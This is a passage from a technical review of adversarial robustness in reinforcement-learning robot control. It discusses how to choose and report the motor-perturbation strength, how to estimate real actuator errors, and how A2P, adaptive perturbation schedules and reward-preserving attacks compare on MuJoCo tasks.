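*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* uses a third scale, on which the perturbation is proportional to the command. The environment executes a + δ · a for each torque a, with δ between -ε and ε. ε is 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. At 0.3, a torque of 1 can change by 0.3, but a torque of 0.1 can change by only 0.03, too little to reverse its direction. An ε of 0.3 on this scale allows a larger change than the usual ε of 0.2 only when the command exceeds two thirds of full power.

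### The strength used in training

Nie and colleagues trained OA-TD3 on Walker2d with several values of the perturbation strength ε and tested every policy at ε = 0.2. Training strengths between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best results. Values at the lower end, such as 0.2, gave higher returns under Random and Biggest, while larger values gave higher returns under Min-Q and Min-OA-Q. Choosing the weight ω involves a similar trade-off.

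The one-step torque task from the previous section shows why training below the test strength is risky. The robot earns 100 times the executed torque, but if the torque exceeds 0.6, it falls and earns nothing. A policy trained purely for the worst case chooses a torque exactly ε below 0.6, where ε is the training strength. The table shows the results when an attacker then uses a strength of 0.2.

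| Training strength | Chosen torque | Reward without an attack | Worst reward at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 10 |

The robot falls when trained at 0.1 because it leaves too little room, while training at 0.3 keeps it upright but loses some reward. In a real training run, the critic is inexact and the search can miss the most harmful perturbation, so the policy may end up closer to the edge than intended. Training at slightly above the test strength compensates for this, which could explain why values up to 0.25 worked well on the walker.

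Tessler and colleagues ran a similar sweep on Hopper in 2019, with α set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. In the probabilistic game, performance peaked between 0.1 and 0.15. In the noisy game, they found no clear relation between α and performance. They settled on 0.1 partly because a larger α gives the adversary more control.

In the noisy game, the 2019 range limits shifts to at most 0.02 at the low end and 0.4 at the high end, so it extends beyond every strength in the 2025 table. However, the best α in 2019 was best for preparing Hopper for a change in mass, and another value might work better against Min-OA-Q.

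Training at one fixed strength can also produce a policy that is robust only near that strength. Schott and colleagues took a HalfCheetah agent that could already run and trained it further against observation attacks. Each resulting agent performed well at the strength it had trained against, but much worse when the attack was significantly weaker or stronger. They used three random seeds per setting and did not test action perturbations, so the effect may be smaller for action attacks.

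The type of disturbance also matters. In the fine-tuning experiments with proportional perturbations, the researchers first trained policies on recorded data, then continued training them with no perturbations, random ones or adversarial ones. In the scores below, 100 is the level of an expert policy.

| Task and test | Further training without perturbations | With random perturbations | With adversarial perturbations |
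|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no perturbation | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, random | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| Ant, no perturbation | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant, random | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant, adversarial | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Under each kind of perturbation, the policy trained on that kind did best. In tests without perturbations, training with random perturbations gave the highest score of the three. The same pattern held on HalfCheetah. A correct ε is therefore not enough if the policy trains on random errors and is later exposed to deliberate ones.

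### The strength used in testing

Nie and colleagues also kept the policies fixed and varied the attack strength. They trained OA-TD3 on Walker2d at a strength of 0.2 and compared it with ordinary TD3 at four test strengths. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3953 and OA-TD3 scored 4725.

| Test strength | Policy | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | TD3 | 3947 | 3835 | 3576 | 2492 |
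| 0.1 | OA-TD3 | 4755 | 4734 | 4709 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | TD3 | 3925 | 3581 | 1938 | 740 |
| 0.2 | OA-TD3 | 4713 | 4637 | 4006 | 1172 |
| 0.3 | TD3 | 3764 | 2356 | 960 | 359 |
| 0.3 | OA-TD3 | 4547 | 4389 | 2318 | 827 |
| 0.4 | TD3 | 3465 | 1508 | 480 | 95 |
| 0.4 | OA-TD3 | 4463 | 4079 | 941 | 351 |

A single row of this table can be misleading. Under Min-OA-Q, OA-TD3 kept 87 percent of its nominal return at 0.1 but only 25 percent at 0.2, so the policy would look robust if tested only at the first strength and fragile if tested only at the second. If the real disturbance is around 0.15, neither test shows what return to expect, because the return falls by almost 3,000 points between the two.

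The benefit of robust training also depends on the perturbation strength. OA-TD3's lead over TD3 is largest at 0.1 under Min-OA-Q (1,607 points), at 0.2 under Min-Q (2,068 points), and at 0.4 under Biggest (2,571 points). Both policies keep walking at low strengths and both fall at very high ones, so the lead peaks in between. The peak comes at a lower strength when the attack is more effective.

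Under Min-OA-Q, OA-TD3 scored 1.6 times as much as TD3 at a perturbation strength of 0.1 and 3.7 times as much at 0.4. But at 0.4 its lead was only 256 points, and both robots had lost more than 90 percent of their nominal return.

The table has no margins of error, but the main results include them for a strength of 0.2. At that strength, the lead of 432 points under Min-OA-Q is about as large as the combined margin. The lead at 0.1 is almost four times the lead at 0.2, so it is better evidence that the training helped against this attack.

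A more useful summary is the strength at which a policy loses half its nominal return. Drawing straight lines between the tested strengths gives these estimates:

| Attack | TD3 | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Q | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Min-OA-Q | 0.13 | 0.16 |

By this measure, robust training let the walker tolerate about 50 percent more disturbance under Min-Q but only about 20 percent more under Min-OA-Q. The results are in the same units as the disturbance, so an engineer can compare them directly with the errors of a real motor. Under Random, neither policy came close to losing half its return, even at ε = 0.4. Random at 0.4 did less damage to both policies than Min-OA-Q at 0.1, so a random test with a large ε cannot replace a deliberate attack with a smaller ε.

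### Measuring a real robot's errors

A motor can deliver the wrong torque for several reasons. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists limits on voltage, current and temperature, which cap the torque and how fast it can change. Motors also respond with a delay and smooth out rapid changes in the command.

A fixed ε is a poor model of delays. If a policy switches from 1 to -1 and the motor responds one step late, the error on that step is 2, ten times an ε of 0.2. The same delay causes no error while the command stays constant. An ε large enough to cover the switch would let an attacker cancel every command. Adding the delay to the simulator and using ε for the remaining errors works better.

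In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) describe a way to fit a simulator to a legged robot. They fix the robot's body in the air so that its legs swing freely, move all the joints back and forth at increasing speed for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the joint positions. Then they estimate the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with twelve joints. To find the values that best reproduce the recorded movement, they run 4,096 simulated copies of the robot in parallel.

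Bjelonic and colleagues did not calculate an ε, but their equation for a single joint provides a way to do it:

I · q̈ + d · q̇ = τ + τ_f

Here q̈ and q̇ are the joint's acceleration and velocity, I is its inertia, d is its damping, τ is the motor torque and τ_f is the friction. Inserting the recorded movement gives the torque that the motor must have delivered. The error on the usual scale is then

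δ = (delivered torque - commanded torque) / maximum torque

For a complete leg, the simulator also has to account for gravity and the movement of the other joints. Acceleration is calculated by differentiating the recorded positions twice, so the recordings need smoothing first, or sensor noise will look like a torque error. If the largest remaining error is 6 newton-metres and the motor's maximum torque is 50, ε should be about 0.12.

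The resulting ε depends on the simulator as well as the robot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) compares two models of the same type of motor. On new recordings, a model based on test-stand measurements had an average position error of 14.20 thousandths of a radian. A model fitted to the robot's own movements, without torque sensors, reduced this to 7.54. A smaller ε may be enough with the better model, but ε also has to cover large errors, which these averages don't show.

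Some of the apparent error in a robot's torque may come from the measurement rather than from a disturbance. In *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025), researchers added measured friction and delay to a robot's simulator. The simulated joints then moved much more like the real ones, but significant torque errors remained. The researchers attribute these partly to effects the simulator left out, such as play in the gears, and partly to the way the robot calculates torque from motor current, using a constant that varies with temperature and between motors.

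The meaning of ε also changes if the policy commands positions instead of torques. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical robot modelled on the simulated Ant, but its policy tells each joint which angle to move to. The simulated Ant's ε of 0.15 is a share of the maximum torque, so it can't be carried over to this robot. In a typical position controller, the torque is proportional to the gap between the commanded and actual angles. If the controller applies 40 newton-metres per radian, perturbing the commanded angle by 0.05 radians changes the torque by 2 newton-metres.

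### A procedure for choosing and reporting ε

These results suggest the following steps for a policy that will control a real machine:

1. Fit the simulator to the robot, including friction and delay, and calculate the torque errors that remain.
2. Set a bound for each motor. A worn knee motor may need 0.2 while the others need only 0.05, and the search for δ can clip each component at its own limit. If a few errors are far larger than the rest, set the bound at a high percentile and test the rare errors separately. Otherwise the attacker could use the rarest error at every step.
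3. Train at the bound and slightly above it. Choose between the resulting policies with different attacks from those in the final test.
4. Test at about half the bound, at the bound, and at one and a half and two times the bound, with all four attacks each time. Min-OA-Q needs a new critic for every strength. Min-Q can use the same critic throughout, if that critic is accurate for the largest perturbations.
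5. Report the nominal return, the return under every attack, and the margins of error. The lowest return found at one strength is also an upper limit on the worst-case return at any larger strength, since a stronger attacker could still choose the smaller perturbations.
6. Test disturbances that don't act through the motors separately. Lee and Lee, for example, test their controllers against both external forces and changes in mass.

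For the motor with a measured bound of 0.12, this means training at 0.12 to 0.15 and testing at 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. The acceptable return depends on the job. For example, the walker may have to keep at least half its speed. A policy that meets this requirement at 0.12 but not at 0.18 can tolerate less than a 50 percent increase in motor error, so its operator should measure the motors again as they wear.

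## Changing the strength during training

A bound measured on a real motor sets the strength for the final test, but training does not have to use that strength throughout. At ε = 0.2, a walker that has not yet learned to balance may fall within a second whatever it does. Every action then leads to about the same low return, so the walker has little to learn from. At ε = 0.01 it can learn to walk, but the perturbations are too small for a steadier gait to raise its return much.

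The right strength also depends on the state. A walker with both feet on the ground can absorb an error that would topple it halfway through a stride. Researchers have therefore tried adjusting the size and frequency of perturbations during training, and varying the size limit by state.

### Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* proposed Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (A2P) in 2024. A2P builds on the noisy game of Tessler and colleagues, in which the environment executes a mixture of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b, and α is the adversary's share of the mixture.

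A preliminary test compared a weak adversary (α = 0.01) with a strong one (α = 0.2). Training against the weak adversary gave about the same nominal performance as ordinary training, while training against the strong one gave markedly lower performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah. When the researchers then changed the robots' mass, the policies trained against the strong adversary lost less performance in most cases. However, the test measured each loss against the policy's own score at normal mass, and a policy with a low score there has less room to fall. Between 0 and 0.2, nominal performance generally fell as α rose, but not steadily, so finding the best fixed value would mean training many policies for each task.

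A2P starts at α = 0.1 and adjusts it as follows:

1. Measure the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's action.
2. Compare d with D, a moving average of earlier distances.
3. Raise α if d is smaller than D, and lower it if d is larger.
4. Replace D with βD + (1 - β)d.
5. Execute (1 - α) · a + α · b, with α kept between 0 and 1.

The change in step 3 is

c · sgn(D - d) · σ(|D - d|)

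where c is a fixed learning rate and σ is presumably the sigmoid function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive inputs. Each change is therefore between half of c and all of c, even if the distance has barely moved. Suppose D is 1.2, d is 0.8 and c is 0.01. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.6, so α rises from 0.1 to 0.106.

The paper's text describes the opposite rule, in which the attack weakens when the two actions are close. The perturbation is α · (b - a), so its length is α times the distance d between the two actions. The formula raises α when d shrinks, which helps keep the perturbation at a steady size. The rule in the text would make small perturbations smaller and large ones larger.

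Neither version uses the agent's reward. A robot that runs well and one that keeps falling could have the same distance between their actions and the adversary's. The paper still presents the rule as a response to the agent's current performance, and Schott and colleagues also describe A2P as strengthening the attack when the agent does well.

A test of different values of β on Hopper gives some indirect evidence about the rule. The table lists average returns with standard deviations.

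| β | No attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2678 ± 857 | 1590 ± 239 |
| 0.1 | 2858 ± 350 | 2420 ± 726 |
| 0.3 | 2737 ± 300 | 2292 ± 777 |
| 0.5 | 3043 ± 477 | 2621 ± 805 |
| 0.7 | 2894 ± 308 | 2328 ± 826 |
| 1.0 | 2972 ± 537 | 2566 ± 791 |

At β = 1, the moving average stays at its starting value of zero. Every distance is then above the average, so under the published formula α can only fall, and it soon reaches zero unless c is tiny. Under the rule in the text, α would rise until the adversary had full control, and the agent could hardly have learned to score 2972. The code therefore probably follows the formula. If so, the policy in the last row trained mostly without an adversary, yet it did about as well as the best one, even under attack. The table is therefore weak evidence that the adaptive adversary made the policies robust.

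The main experiments are more favourable. The researchers added A2P to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, and trained on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid with five random seeds. They then varied each robot's mass and the friction together, using 11 values of each, for 121 combinations per task. For example, Hopper's mass ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times the normal value, and its friction from 0.6 to 1.2 times.

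A2P did better than both ordinary SAC and SAC with a fixed α on all four tasks, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. During training, its nominal performance stayed close to that of ordinary SAC, while SAC with a fixed α had lower nominal performance. The size of A2P's advantage is hard to judge because the paper shows the results as heat maps without overall averages and does not give the value of the fixed α.

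In another comparison, on Hopper and Walker, the adversary still chose its actions but the strength α varied at random. Policies trained with A2P tolerated the changes in mass and friction better than policies trained this way, which is the most direct evidence that A2P's rule for setting α has a benefit beyond varying it.

All 121 combinations are changes of dynamics, however. Nobody perturbed the finished policies' actions, so their returns under Min-Q or Min-OA-Q are unknown.

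### Starting from a robot that can already walk

Training can also avoid the early problem by introducing perturbations only after the agent has learned the task. Such an agent can come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps without new interaction. Offline training usually keeps the policy close to the recorded actions because the critic is unreliable for other actions.

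That restriction leaves the policy poorly prepared for faulty motors, as Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, found. They multiplied each motor's torque by a factor that stayed constant for the whole episode, within the proportional limits given in the previous section. To find the most harmful factors, they used differential evolution, a search that improves a population of candidates:

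1. Draw a population of random perturbations, 15 for each motor (45 for Hopper and 120 for Ant).
2. For each member, create a rival by adding a scaled difference between two other members to the best perturbation so far.
3. Mix the rival with the original, taking each component from the rival with probability 0.7, and clip the result to the allowed range.
4. Run the policy under both perturbations and keep the one that gives the lower average reward.
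5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 generations.

This search measures actual returns, so an inaccurate critic does not affect its results. But it needs many episodes because it tries 1,350 candidates for Hopper and 3,600 for Ant. It also cannot adapt a perturbation to the robot's state, so it models a worn motor better than a deliberate attacker.

The table compares TD3 trained in the simulator with TD3+BC, an offline version that trained on recordings of an expert policy.

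| Task | Method | Nominal | Random factors | Most harmful factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | 3439 | 2706 | 487 |
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 3597 | 2027 | 424 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 7076 | 5801 | 3713 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3+BC | 11713 | 9034 | 1227 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5154 | 3349 | 685 |
| Ant | TD3+BC | 4715 | 3317 | -1209 |

On HalfCheetah, the offline policy was much faster without faults but kept only a tenth of its return under the most harmful ones. On Hopper, both policies failed. When three offline methods learned from more varied recordings of a less skilled HalfCheetah, their average return under the most harmful faults rose from 595 to 3281, but their average return without faults fell from 10814 to 5536.

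Ayabe and colleagues also tried perturbing the recorded actions, but this did not work. With adversarial perturbations, the average nominal return on HalfCheetah dropped to 857. The recorded rewards and next states still belonged to the original actions, so the policies learned the wrong consequences for the perturbed actions.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, a follow-up from the same group, had policies learn the right actions by interacting with the environment. The researchers pretrained each policy with TD3+BC for 5 million steps, then trained it for another million with ordinary TD3 on a robot with perturbed motors. They dropped the requirement to stay close to the recorded actions because it slowed the policy's adaptation. As before, scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

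| Task and test | Pretraining only | Perturbed training from scratch | Pretraining, then perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, nominal | 111.1 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 13.7 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, nominal | 96.6 | 34.2 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 12.1 | 27.6 | 55.3 |
| Ant, nominal | 119.9 | 34.4 | 130.0 |
| Ant, adversarial | -21.0 | 24.0 | 91.6 |

Policies trained with perturbations from the start never learned to walk well on HalfCheetah or Ant. The two games of Tessler and colleagues also failed on these tasks in the 2025 comparison, so the table supports the explanation that early interference prevented learning. The support is only partial because the pretrained policies also had 5 million earlier updates. Policies that start out competent still need suitable perturbations. In the comparison of fixed strengths, the best policies under each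 kind of disturbance had trained on that kind.

### Changing how often perturbations occur

The fine-tuning experiments kept ε fixed and varied q, the probability of a perturbation, while the tests always used q = 1. The text defines q as the share of perturbed episodes, but the published algorithm applies it separately at every step. With q = 0.1, the text's definition would give the robot a constant fault in one episode out of ten, whereas the algorithm would give it an intermittent fault in every episode.

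In the experiments above, q stayed at 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The researchers then compared this with two schedules over 3 million steps. The linear schedule adds the same amount to q at every update. The adaptive schedule evaluates the policy regularly and changes q according to its score:

Δq = η · (R̄ₙ - R̄ₙ₋₁), where R̄ₙ = βRₙ + (1 - β)R̄ₙ₋₁

Rₙ is the latest average score and R̄ₙ is its moving average. Perturbations become more frequent when the score improves and rarer when it falls. The researchers set β to 0.9, which gives the latest evaluation nine tenths of the weight, so the average smooths very little. They set η to 1.0 for Hopper, 0.7 for HalfCheetah and 0.3 for Ant. These values make sense if scores are scaled so that an expert's score is 1. On the 100-point scale, a one-point change could move q from 0 to 1.

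Adding up the changes gives a simpler description of the adaptive rule. As long as q stays between 0 and 1, the intermediate scores cancel:

qₙ = q₀ + η · (R̄ₙ - R̄₀)

The probability q therefore depends only on how far the current score is above the starting score. On Ant, an improvement from 0.9 to 1.2 raises q by 0.09, however long it took. The evaluations include perturbations at the current q, so more frequent perturbations lower the score, which reduces q until the policy improves again.

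An appendix gives a condition under which raising q is safe. If the expected return changes by at most L times the change in q, then after the policy improves by ΔJ, q can rise by up to ΔJ / L without making the return lower than it was before the improvement. The adaptive rule raises q by η times the measured improvement, so it roughly meets this condition when η is at most 1 / L.

The paper does not estimate L, but it can be estimated from the pretrained scores if q is the share of perturbed episodes. The expected score is then a weighted average of the nominal and perturbed scores, and L is the gap between the two. For the pretrained policies, the gap is 0.97 on Hopper, 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 1.41 on Ant, which limits η to about 1.03, 1.18 and 0.71. All three chosen values of η are below these limits. As a policy becomes more robust, the gap narrows and larger increases in q become safe.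 A linear schedule raises q regardless of the gap, even when learning has stalled.

The table shows the scores after 1, 2 and 3 million steps. The researchers set the linear schedule's final q so that both schedules had the same average q.

| Task and test | Fixed q, 1M | Linear, 1M | Adaptive, 1M | Linear, 2M | Adaptive, 2M | Linear, 3M | Adaptive, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, nominal | 84.3 | 95.1 | 100.2 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
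| Hopper, adversarial | 83.5 | 30.7 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah, nominal | 89.7 | 91.7 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 55.3 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| Ant, nominal | 130.0 | 125.0 | 124.8 | 130.5 | 131.0 | 123.7 | 130.8 |
| Ant, adversarial | 91.6 | 84.6 | 98.2 | 104.2 | 115.7 | 117.7 | 118.5 |

After 3 million steps, the two schedules were almost equally robust, but the adaptive one had the higher nominal score on every task, by 21.0 points on Hopper, 4.3 on HalfCheetah and 7.1 on Ant. The researchers think the linear schedule scored lower because its stored experience came to consist mostly of perturbed steps, which gave the policy little practice at normal walking.

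The final scores make the Hopper result look more secure than it is. Under the adaptive schedule, the nominal score fell from 100.2 to 75.0 and then recovered to 97.5, so stopping at 2 million steps would have reversed the comparison. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained with a different offline method and fine-tuned with SAC under the adaptive schedule. Hopper's adversarial score rose from 15.8 to 66.9, but its nominal score dropped from 107.6 to 73.6. Both scores improved on HalfCheetah and Ant.

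There are no results for fixed q beyond 1 million steps, so longer training could explain some of the later gains. At 1 million steps, the adaptive schedule led fixed q by 4 to 8 points under adversarial perturbations.

### Constant faults and step-by-step attacks

The same researchers also tried fine-tuning with a new perturbation at every step. They computed each one with five steps of projected gradient descent on a critic, so this method is a version of Min-Q with perturbations proportional to the torque. The next table gives the scores after 3 million steps.

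| Task | Fine-tuning | Nominal | Constant faults | Step-by-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 111.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Hopper | Constant faults, adaptive q | 97.5 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Hopper | Step-by-step attack | 79.2 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 96.6 | 12.1 | 35.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Constant faults, adaptive q | 93.0 | 75.1 | 51.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Step-by-step attack | 70.1 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
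| Ant | None | 119.9 | -21.0 | 72.1 |
| Ant | Constant faults, adaptive q | 130.8 | 118.5 | 49.6 |
| Ant | Step-by-step attack | 130.4 | 103.1 | 97.1 |

Each kind of training worked best against the kind of perturbation it used. On Ant, training with constant faults lowered the policy's score against the step-by-step attack from 72.1 to 49.6. A policy can learn to compensate for a motor that is always weak, for example by commanding more torque, but this does not help when the error changes at every step.

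The pretrained Ant policy scored 72.1 under the step-by-step attack and -21.0 under constant faults. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation at every step can also repeat the same one, so the best step-by-step attack must do at least as much damage as the best constant fault. The gradient search, or the critic it used, therefore missed perturbations that do far more damage. Searching directly for a harmful constant perturbation is a useful extra check on any critic-based attack.

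Both tests are also limited because the researchers designed the perturbations against the pretrained policy, not against each fine-tuned one. The constant faults did not appear in training, but they still targeted the pretrained policy's weaknesses. A search against the fine-tuned policies could find new weaknesses and lower every score in the schedule comparison.

### Reward-preserving attacks

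A schedule for q treats all states alike, whereas Schott and colleagues adjust the strength separately in each state. They allow an attack only if the agent can still obtain a chosen share α of what it stands to lose. This α is unrelated to the mixing coefficient in A2P. For an action a in state s, the condition is

value under the attack ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [Q_nominal(s, a) - Q_worst(s, a)]

Q_nominal is the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the most harmful attack. The value on the left also assumes a policy that has adapted to the attack. If Q_nominal is 400, Q_worst is 100 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 280 must still be achievable under the attack. The constraint allows every attack at α = 0 and no harmful attack at α = 1.

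A strong perturbation may satisfy the condition on open ground because the agent has time to recover, but the attacker has to use a weaker one on the narrow bridge from the previous section.

The right-hand side can also be written as α · Q_nominal + (1 - α) · Q_worst, the same kind of weighted sum that OA-TD3 maximises with its weight ω. It determines when a safer route becomes worthwhile. Approximately, the agent changes its preference if

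worst-case gain > α / (1 - α) · nominal loss

Suppose a detour lowers the agent's score by 20 points when nothing goes wrong. At α = 0.6, the agent takes the detour if it raises the worst-case score by more than 30 points. At α = 0.9, the detour would have to raise it by more than 180.

Someone still has to choose a sensible maximum strength. If the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, Q_worst is the same for every action, and the weighted sum ranks actions exactly as Q_nominal does. The agent then learns the ordinary policy and gains no robustness.

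In a small grid world with known dynamics, Schott and colleagues compared training with reward-preserving attacks to ordinary worst-case planning. The agent had to reach a goal worth 1 point without entering squares that deducted 1 point and ended the episode. With a large set of possible changes to the dynamics, worst-case planning produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. The agent trained with reward-preserving attacks reached the goal.

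For neural networks, neither the best policy nor the two returns are known, so the method estimates them:

1. A slowly updated copy of the current policy stands in for the best policy.
2. One critic learns the return under attacks of constant strength. Its estimates at zero and at the maximum strength give the two ends of the gap.
3. Another critic learns the return if the next perturbation has a given strength and later ones are reward-preserving.
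4. The attacker tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the previous one, and finds the largest that meets the condition.
5. It draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution, with a 1 percent chance of exceeding that limit.

Step 5 makes most attacks mild but keeps some strong ones in the data so that the critics stay accurate across the whole range. Before the cap on the maximum strength is applied, the average draw is only about 22 percent of the limit, so the agent usually keeps more than a share α of the gap. An α of 0.6 in these experiments is therefore gentler than the definition suggests.

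Schott and colleagues took a HalfCheetah agent trained with SAC for 20 million steps and trained it under attack for up to 30 million more, with several values of α. They tested it at observation-attack strengths from 0 to 0.2, measured as the length of the change to the observation. Intermediate values of α worked best, and 0.6 gave the best balance overall. The attacks were too destructive at very low values, and the agent gained little robustness at very high ones.

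Drawing a random strength between zero and a maximum during training made agents robust over a wide range of attack strengths, unlike training at one constant strength. It is a good and much simpler alternative. The agent trained at α = 0.6 was among the best in most tests. Some agents trained with constant or random settings did slightly better at particular strengths, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

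All of these attacks falsified observations. The paper includes an algorithm for attacks on the dynamics, in which the attacker also sees the agent's action, but leaves testing it to future work. The best α for action attacks is therefore unknown and may not be 0.6.

### Comparing the three methods

The methods respond to different signals, and their published tests barely overlap.

| Method | What changes | Signal | Tests |
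|---|---|---|---|
| A2P | The adversary's share of the action | Distance between the agent's and adversary's actions | Changed mass and friction on four tasks, and an observation attack on Hopper |
| Adaptive schedule for q | How often perturbations occur | Change in the policy's average score | Proportional action perturbations on three tasks |
| Reward-preserving attacks | The largest strength allowed in each state | Learned estimates of the return that remains achievable | Observation attacks on HalfCheetah |

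A2P's signal takes the least computation but has the weakest connection to learning, because it contains no information about reward. The schedule for q uses the score itself, but a single average doesn't show which states are dangerous. The critics in reward-preserving attacks can show this if they are accurate. A critic that overestimates the remaining return would allow attacks that are too strong, and one that underestimates it would make training too easy.

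Only the schedule for q has been tested under action perturbations, and the weaknesses of its test attacks limit those results. OA-TD3 would be a convenient starting point for reward-preserving attacks on actions because it already trains both an ordinary critic and an adversary-aware one. Together they estimate the two ends of the gap for the current policy, and a search could use these estimates to limit ε in each state. Comparing the resulting policy with OA-TD3 policies trained with a fixed ε and with a random ε, using newly trained critics for the attacks, would show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.
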